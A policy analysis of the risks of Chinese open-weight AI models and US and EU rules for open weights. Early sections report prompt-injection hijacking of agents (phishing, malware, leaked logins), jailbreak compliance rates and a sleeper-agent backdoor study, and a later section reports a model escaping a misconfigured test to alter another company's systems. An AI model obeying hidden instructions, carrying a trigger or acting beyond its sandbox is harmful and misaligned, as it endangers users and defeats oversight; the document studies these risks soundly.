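Some risks of using a Chinese model depend on where it runs. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to servers in China. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on American machines avoids this, because the weights are a file of numbers with no connection to the developer. Any behaviour the developer trained into the model remains.

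In 2025, CAISI examined that behaviour by comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It measured general ability and cost, and tested for three kinds of fault.

The first was hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a user's email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

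When CAISI also applied a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Hijacking and jailbreaking harm different people. Hijacking endangers the company that runs the agent, so that company, or a regulator acting for it, can reduce the danger by choosing another model. Jailbreaking endangers everyone else, because the attacker is the person making the request. If Airbnb stopped using Chinese models, attackers could still get the same answers from R1-0528.

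CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, under an administration that wants American models to win, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. But the gaps were too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation, and weak safeguards persisted into 2026. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These results don't point to sabotage, since a developer that spends less on safety training would produce the same pattern.

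In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with severe security flaws in about 19% of ordinary cases. The rate rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that has no bearing on how to write it. The researchers thought the increase could be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, since a model that learns to treat certain subjects as bad may also do worse work on them. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this effect.

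### Hidden triggers and other suspicions

The most serious suspicion is that a developer might plant a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular word, date or situation triggers harmful behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in January 2024 that this is possible by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests that used only the 2023 date would not have revealed it.

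No public evidence shows a deliberate trigger of this kind in a Chinese model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that there is evidence of propaganda but only "a potential for sleeper agents". When the two House committees opened their investigation, the House Select Committee on China claimed in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the companies' decisions threatened critical infrastructure. Seven months later, the committees warned in their report that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may contain risks that are hard to detect, wherever it comes from.

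He is right that a fault nobody has found is weak support for an argument. A model's origin still matters somewhat, because Beijing could order a Chinese developer to plant a trigger and lacks that power over American developers. Doing so would be a considerable risk, since thousands of foreign researchers can study the weights for as long as they like, and one confirmed discovery could ruin the market for Chinese models everywhere. The input that activates the trigger would also have to reach a copy that the developer cannot contact, although an agent that reads web pages might encounter it there.

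| Concern | State of the evidence | Does running the model on American servers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Established for DeepSeek's own service | Yes |
| Agents obey an attacker's hidden instructions | Measured in DeepSeek models of 2025 | No |
| Answers favour Beijing's views | Measured in DeepSeek models of 2025 | No, though retraining may help |
| Code is less secure on sensitive subjects | Measured in DeepSeek R1, intent unknown | No |
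| Developer has planted a trigger | Suspected, with no public case | No |

A company can reduce the damage from most of these faults by limiting what the model can do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything the model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted, checks that model files have not changed, and uses several overlapping guardrails. These precautions make sense with any model, but a power station or a small hospital may not have the staff to take them, so the case for restricting Chinese models is stronger there than at a company like DoorDash.

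### What Beijing could do with American dependence

The House committees compare Chinese open models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

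Unlike Huawei's equipment, which needed maintenance and updates from its maker, a downloaded model keeps running even if its developer disappears, so Beijing cannot switch off Anysphere's copy of Kimi K2.5. A company can also replace a model more quickly than a country can replace its radio masts. But a government that wanted to remove Chinese models would find them harder to locate than masts, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product without telling anyone where it came from.

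Developers in Japan and Singapore have already built models on Chinese ones. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model, partly funded by a government programme. People who inspected its configuration files then discovered that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen as its base.

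Beijing's strongest lever is the supply of new versions, because users who depend on regular free improvements will be hurt if these stop or become expensive. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them, such as cloud services. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

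China would gain influence over standards more slowly. Programmers write their tools for the models that most people use. Rogin and Frankel warn that Beijing could gain undue influence over technical standards, safety rules and even political assumptions in software that hospitals, banks and armed forces rely on for decades. China can also promote its models through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

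So far this evidence shows wide adoption and an intention to profit from it, but it includes no case in which Beijing used a foreign country's reliance on Chinese weights to win a concession. Users can also switch to another model in minutes on the same marketplace that measures the popularity of Chinese models, an option Huawei's customers lacked. Switching protects a company only if another model is good enough and cheap enough.

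### Would American limits send customers to China?

Opponents of limits argue that many organisations want a model they can run and alter themselves, but the best American companies mostly sell access to closed models. If Washington also stops American developers from publishing strong open-weight models, the argument goes, these customers will have only Chinese ones to choose from.

The White House accepted much of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that open models could become global standards in some fields and therefore have "geostrategic value". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to lead in open models or risk letting China become "the world's AI producer". In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues on safety grounds that Washington should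 make safer American open models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the worldwide supply to Chinese developers.

The OpenRouter figures are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. Chinese models roughly tripled their share of its traffic in eight months while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked, so a legal limit did not cause the shift. American companies caused part of it by keeping their best models closed to sell access to them, and Chinese companies caused the rest by offering good, cheap models. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published American open-weight models, but Uren judges them "just not as good as the Chinese ones".

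Only people who now use American open-weight models could switch as a direct result of a limit on American releases, and they are a minority of open-model users on OpenRouter. No government has tried such a limit on a leading developer, so nobody has measured how many of these users would choose a Chinese model and how many would pay for a closed American one.

Limits would probably affect future models more than existing ones. A company has to commit money and chips to a model many months before it can publish the weights. If it fears that an agency will forbid the release, it may keep the model closed from the start or not train it. The House committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. A badly designed limit would make that gap harder to close, even if American developers lost few customers when it took effect.

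How much limits would hurt American developers' ability to compete depends on which models the government restricts. Airbnb, for example, can answer questions about a cancelled booking without a model that can break into a browser. If the limits covered only models that tests had shown to be dangerous, American developers could still compete for most ordinary work.

Programming is the difficult case because repairing software and attacking it require overlapping skills. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. If an American rule barred the publication of a model with the same abilities, programmers who wanted the best open-weight model would use GLM-5.3 or its successor. Attackers would have that model too, so the rule would prevent little harm while giving up that part of the market. A rule limited to models clearly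 more dangerous than any published abroad would keep from attackers something they did not already have, and customers could not get an equivalent from China.

The displacement argument is therefore convincing against limits on models that only match what China has already released, but much weaker against limits on models well above that level, such as GPT-6 Astra. Customers would still be unable to run such a model themselves, but China could not offer them an equivalent until it caught up.

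### Do American open weights equip China?

People who favour limits point out that anyone in China can download an American open-weight model too. In their best-known example, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. They retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so it could help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

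Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not enforce the ban once Chinese military researchers had a copy of Llama. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own, and a few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. The researchers claimed that their model, ChatBIT, beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this, and Reuters did not establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service. The episode shows that Chinese military researchers will use American weights and that a licence will not stop them, but it gives little evidence of how much they gained.

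Since then the Chinese armed forces have acquired better models at home. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, reports that DeepSeek has become integral to the army's efforts to streamline its medical system. It adds that the Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies in February 2026 for assisting the army. American companies have also begun to build on Chinese models. In January 2025 DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Llama, an American model, and a year later the American company Anysphere built its own on Kimi, a Chinese one.

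China's army would gain little today from an American open-weight model that is weaker than the free Chinese ones. If an American company published a model as strong as its best closed one, the army would gain a lot, because the recent lag of four to seven months in hacking would disappear. The army could also retrain the model for secret work and run it without any American provider seeing its requests.

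Publishing American models would also undercut the controls on chip exports, because a published model contains the results of training that an American company has already paid for. China would then need chips only to adapt and run it. *Two Loops* describes a related advantage in industry. Efficient open models need less computing power to run, so Chinese factories can use them widely and collect valuable production data without the newest hardware. The Commission concludes that even successful controls on training might not stop China from building this advantage. But Chinese developers currently supply the open models that make it possible, and American limits would not take those models away.

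McGuire thinks Washington has confused two problems. "The problem with open-source Chinese models is not that they're open-source," he told Rogin and Frankel. "It's that they're Chinese." His distinction holds for propaganda and hidden triggers, which concern the developer's loyalties, but not for misuse, because a criminal can remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one.

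### What Washington is considering

By December 2026 the American government had done more to limit Chinese models in its own offices than in the private sector. An order from the Department of Homeland Security excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. But Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

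Officials disagree about whether private companies should keep access to Chinese models. Rogin and Frankel report that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favour harsher action against Chinese developers, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is more sympathetic to keeping their models available. Some officials fear that a crackdown would weaken American software companies and still leave the rest of the world's market to China.

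The mildest proposal is to make companies disclose that they use Chinese models. In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to do this on their websites. The aim is to embarrass companies into changing supplier without banning the models, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would give the government better information than OpenRouter can, but only about companies that know which models they use. A hotel chain that buys a booking assistant from a startup may not know that it was built on Qwen.

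The House committees make 12 recommendations for stronger measures in their report. They would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies from spending cybersecurity grants on them. To reveal where a product's models come from, they propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside it (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

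The ban on contract work could also cover American models built on Chinese ones. A software company that wrote code for an agency with Cursor's own model, for example, would be using a model derived from China's Kimi. The government would have to decide whether the ban applies in such cases, and how much retraining makes a Chinese model American.

Mark Montgomery of FDD told Smalley that companies and utilities will always put a lower price ahead of security. If he is right, warnings alone will achieve little, and the committees' first group of recommendations, to build an American alternative, matters most. The committees propose a national programme that would offer qualified developers public computing power and shared testing, and use federal purchases to guarantee some demand. Developers would also get lawful access to leading American models for training, which amounts to permitted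 distillation. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate this idea.

Congress has taken up part of this programme in a bill that advanced in September. The bill would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). It makes sense to do both, because a warning about Chinese models is more useful to a company that has an alternative. A limit on American releases would remove the alternative that the bill is trying to create.

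CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and to set testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. The 72-hour deadline is very short, since CAISI and its British counterpart needed a week for a preliminary report on Kimi K3. The standards for cloud companies look more practical, because a few large companies run these models for many small customers.

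Bessent has also threatened to sanction developers that copy American models on an industrial scale and to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Listing a company does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.AI was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

### Would Beijing stop the releases itself?

Every estimate of what American limits would achieve assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, but Beijing has given mixed signals about that. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), concern about American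 models such as Mythos had strengthened the wish to protect Chinese ones.

Ten days later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. Many listeners took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Graham Webster disagrees in *Podcast edition launches with 'Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?'* (Here It Comes newsletter, August 2026). He points out that the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi next called for security and control.

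Webster thinks Beijing permits open releases because they bring large benefits at a risk it considers acceptable so far. The releases attract attention to Chinese startups and help them win investors and staff. These startups lack the chips to serve huge numbers of customers while training their next models, so they benefit when others run their current ones. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices charged by the American companies that chip controls are meant to protect.

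He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because the state already watches the platforms they would have to organise on, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to end it. Two weeks after he wrote this, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight hacking model to date. Beijing evidently tolerated that release too, or did not act in time.

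If Beijing changes its mind about open models, it has the means to act quickly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, explains in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that regulators held up some models for three to six months in 2023 while they wrote their first rules. Developers now have to run many tests and submit the results before release, and most of the tests cover political and social content. Sheehan thinks regulators could extend this system to cover cyberattacks fairly smoothly. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

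If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the case for American limits would change. Criminals would lose their main source of new open-weight models, so an American developer that withheld a dangerous model would keep it from them for longer. The Chinese army would still have its suppliers' newest models, but these would be secret, and outsiders would find it harder to measure how far behind the models were. Companies such as Anysphere could keep using the weights they had downloaded, but they would need a new supplier for newer models. If American developers could not publish a replacement, those companies would have to buy access to a closed model.

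## What rules could apply to open weights short of a ban?

In July 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its report, compared three options: restrict the most capable weights, for example through licences or export controls; monitor the models and prepare to act; or leave them alone, and perhaps promote them with subsidies and government purchases.

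NTIA chose monitoring because nobody had shown that published weights added enough risk to justify restrictions, or ruled out that they someday would. Restrictions would also have kept outside researchers from collecting the missing evidence. They might have driven investment and talent to more permissive countries, and the risks would persist if foreign developers kept publishing. But if the government neither restricted nor monitored the models, officials would learn of a danger late and have no plan for it. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

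President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. His administration has since moved towards promoting open models, and in August 2026 it exempted them from its voluntary tests, as The Straits Times reported.

### What would have justified a restriction

NTIA wanted agencies to choose warning signs for each risk, set thresholds in advance and list possible responses. It said the government should consider intervening if a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

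The report illustrates this with a grid for a person who uses a model to make a weapon. One side shows how much training the person still needs, and the other shows how hard the materials are to get. If the person needs a doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the report recommends no action. If a master's degree is enough and the law does not restrict the suppliers, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could make the weapon even though the suppliers are heavily regulated, restricting models is the only option left, because the materials are already controlled.

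Policymakers' time to decide runs from when a closed model gains an ability to when an open-weight model matches it. NTIA calls this period the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during this period because nobody can remove an ability from circulation once it is public. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the best closed models as an early warning.

Researchers have since measured fairly well how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. In 2026 it was about four to seven months for hacking. Closed models also gave the warning NTIA expected. In April, Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated the browser attacks that the open-weight GLM-5.3 would be capable of by the end of August. But no agency had set a threshold that would trigger a response. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling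 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that governments regard restricting weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for imposing it.

A restriction would now come too late to address browser exploits, but it may still be in time to address more advanced attacks, since no open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra in public tests. The evidence on biology does not yet fit NTIA's grid. OpenAI compared gpt-oss's test scores with experts' scores, but this does not establish whether a hobbyist could now make a weapon. No one has measured the benefits of open weights on a scale that allows a direct comparison with the risks, so "substantially outweigh" remains a matter of judgement.

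### Where a rule can take hold

A rule is most effective when it applies before release, while the developer still controls every copy of the weights. An order to the developer after release achieves very little. A national rule also does not bind developers abroad, although a government can make compliance a condition of selling in its market.

Rules could also apply to the sites that host weights. NTIA suggests that the government could require these sites to remove restricted models or offer them only in certain cases. Hugging Face is the dominant site, so removal there would stop many casual users. But a site usually recognises a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Altering a single weight changes the hash, so the site would need other ways to detect modified copies. People could also use file-sharing networks or foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

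Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so the government could regulate the cloud companies that rent it out. It could require them to identify customers who rent enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3, or to filter requests when they offer the model as a service. These rules would still work after the weights are published. They would not cover smaller models on private machines, and a company that rents out bare computers may not know what its customers run on them.

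Foreign cloud providers are harder to regulate, but the United States has some power over those that use American chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule covers access to chips, but it shows that export law can affect what happens in a foreign data centre.

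A government can also restrict which open-weight models it buys or uses, though that does not stop attackers. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk.

### Export controls and published weights

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American rule to place export controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending their weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published one, because controlling them would achieve little when anyone could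 download a better model for free.

Under this rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India but not to post them publicly online. The exemption followed American export law, which generally does not cover published information. Officials also judged at the time that the benefits of open weights were greater than the risks.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The first export control on a frontier model to take effect was therefore the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Commerce can send such a letter without first writing a general rule.

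Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Commerce cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Commerce had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2. It might try to stop an American developer before it publishes its weights, but forbidding publication raises a constitutional question.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* collects arguments for and against the view that the amendment protects model weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the agency that weights communicate information to a computer, as a compiled program does, and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. Mozilla pointed to court decisions that treat source code as expressive.

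In the best-known precedent, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but it withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers exchange ideas through source code but cannot do so through weights, which weakens the comparison between the two. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted it.

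A rule's chances in court would probably depend on its form. A law that required an official's permission before publication would look like a licence to print, which American courts treat with great suspicion. A duty to test a model and report the results would let the developer decide whether to publish, though companies might object to forced disclosure. Rules for cloud companies would be easier to defend because they cover running a model, not publishing it.

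### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for open-weight models. Since August 2025 it has applied to developers, including foreign ones, that put general-purpose models on the EU market. They must normally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

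The first two duties do not apply to a model with public weights and a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer that requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as some Chinese companies now do, does not qualify for this exemption.

Open-weight models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights makes protection against theft largely pointless, but the other duties still apply.

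A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, has reportedly committed to it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but for an open-weight model this can only stop the developer from distributing more copies. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

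The threshold of 10^25 operations can miss strong models. A common estimate of training effort multiplies the number of weights in use by the number of tokens and by six. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although it was among the strongest open-weight models when it appeared in December 2024. NTIA had warned that any numerical limit might become outdated. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to know that the model is dangerous.

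### Compulsory tests for all capable models

The United States could require tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, as Dario Amodei proposed in a July 2026 post for Anthropic. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt, according to Quartz (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that developers also use outside evaluators and keep disclosing risks and incidents.

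OpenAI has similarly asked for independent assessment and "evaluation gates" before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators also wanted the power to block unsafe models.

The American AI Security Act gives the most detailed procedure. The Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models, and developers would generally have to carry out the recommendations of a National Security Agency (NSA) review before release.

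A closed provider could often meet a safety requirement by adding a filter or limiting a function to vetted customers. The developer of an open-weight model would have to change the weights or keep them private. A rule that set the same requirement for both would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture.

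This criticism is more credible because OpenAI and Anthropic both want the tests, but it does not justify exempting open models. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a hacking test, the model reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If Muse Spark 1.1 needed rigorous tests, Meta should not be able to skip them for 1.2 just because anyone could download it.

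Passing a test means less for an open-weight model, however, because nobody can correct a mistaken approval once the weights are out. The bill also sets a deadline after which a developer may proceed without approval. This is riskier for open weights, because a staffing problem at the NSA could lead to an irreversible release. Congress could set a longer deadline for open weights, but then the law would no longer treat open and closed models alike.

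### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want how open a model is to depend on demonstrated safety, with developers opening a model only if they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds, and governments would turn them into policy. At present, one company may consider a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation.

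One possible rule would set three levels of access based on risk. Anyone could download a low-risk model, vetted institutions could download a riskier one, and the most dangerous models would be available only as a hosted service. A model that failed the test for one level would move to a more restricted one. Evaluators could relax the restrictions if better safeguards appeared or if a comparable model was already public.

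The middle level is fragile because any institution with a copy can leak it. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A regulator could require recipients to match the developer's security, but few universities could afford that.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes policies that favour one type of model over another. It argues that open and closed models suit different tasks, and that concerns about hacking should apply to AI generally. In its view, restrictions on open models would reduce competition and weaken American companies' position abroad, and could make it easier for a government to interfere with access to information and services. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gives that last point some support.

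Cato's case is weaker on safety. Its article says Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the attackers were OpenAI's models. More importantly, it doesn't address the main reason to treat open weights differently, which is that nobody can recall them once they're published. A fair rule could hold every release to the same two tests: how much harm would follow if the developer was wrong, and whether anyone could stop it. Open-weight models would still do worse on the second test, but because of how they work, not because officials prefer closed companies.

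### Publication after a delay

A government could also let developers publish dangerous models after a period of early access for defenders. The rule would apply to models with an ability that defenders can use to protect themselves, such as finding software flaws. The developer or a regulator would choose the defenders and decide when the period ends, and would extend it if a test found the model still too dangerous to publish.

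The window could end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. With a fixed date, everyone knows how long they have, but the weights are released even if the repairs are unfinished. A condition avoids this, but it may never be met, especially if the developer earns more while the model stays closed.

In his 2024 comments to NTIA, Anthony Barrett suggested that developers first offer secured access to a model and publish its weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerged over a sufficient time. But a hosted model has filters that are removed when the weights are published, so a period without harm shows only that the model is safe with its filters. The trial would be more informative if vetted testers used the model without them.

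Foreign releases limit how long any window can be useful, and even a short one works only if defenders act quickly.

A delay also gives researchers time to study the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but acknowledges that frontier models may pose unfamiliar risks, while the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood. A few months of hosted use before the weights are released would reduce that uncertainty, even if defenders fixed little in that time.

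### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to reward developers for publishing weights. The leading American companies want to cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Courts ban price fixing outright and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Lawfare describes a joint pause in development as a hard case and expects more uncertainty where companies share unreleased models or private safety research. The companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate.

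Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Independent evaluators would test each model before release, and a model that failed would stay closed. Congress would have to decide whether the company kept its protection after a failure. If the company kept it, a company that disliked open releases would gain from failing. If the company lost it, the evaluators would face pressure to approve the model.

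The schedule is meant to let companies plan their products around American open releases, which they can't do now because those releases are voluntary and irregular. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese releases had one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

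The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models would suit the scheme. A release has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The first two requirements conflict in programming, because a model that codes much better than GLM-5.3 is probably also better at cyberattacks. The scheme works best for models about as capable as the Chinese ones. Such models would add little risk but might attract fewer customers. The scheme also binds only companies that want the protection, and many supporters of open models want to reduce those companies' market power.

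*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring large developers to publish small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Outside researchers could then study safety problems without the full model. This would answer NTIA's concern that restrictions make AI less transparent, but a small model would not replace a leading one for a company or an army.

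### One model under the four designs

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January and wants to publish its weights. The model builds browser exploits twice as often as GLM-5.3, but in biology it is no better than models anyone can already download. A foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in June.

Under compulsory tests, the NSA would find little added risk in biology but a serious added risk in hacking. The developer could sell hosted access with filters, but to publish the weights it would have to remove the hacking skill, which would probably damage the programming skill that customers want. The developer would therefore keep the weights private, unless the NSA missed its deadline.

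Under a tiered system, the more serious risk would determine the model's level, so its weakness in biology would not lower that level. Vetted security teams could download the model, and everyone else would use a filtered service. After the foreign release in June, releasing the American model would add much less risk, and evaluators could let anyone download it too.

A delay suits this model well because defenders can use its coding skill to find and repair flaws. A three-month delay would give them exclusive access until the end of March. The developer would then publish the weights about two months before the foreign equivalent appeared. Attackers would therefore get the ability about two months earlier, which would be worthwhile only if wider access helped defenders more than attackers.

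Under the antitrust exchange, evaluators would probably reject the model in January. The developer could meet its obligation with an older model that codes about as well as GLM-5.3. But if it had never asked for antitrust protection, the scheme would not stop it from publishing the new model immediately.

| Design | Who has the weights in February? | What happens after the foreign release in June? |
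|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests | Only the developer | The developer can ask for a new review |
| Tiers | The developer and vetted defenders | Evaluators can allow public download |
| Three-month delay | Only the developer, while defenders use a hosted version | The weights have been public since the end of March |
| Antitrust exchange, if the developer takes part | Only the developer, though an older model is public | The model may pass its next evaluation |

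If the model were strong in virology rather than hacking, a three-month delay would be the riskiest rule, because vaccine makers could not prepare a defence in that time. Tests or tiers would keep the model closed at first, but the developer could retrain it without the virology material and submit it again. This would probably remove less of what most customers want than removing the hacking skill from a coding model would.
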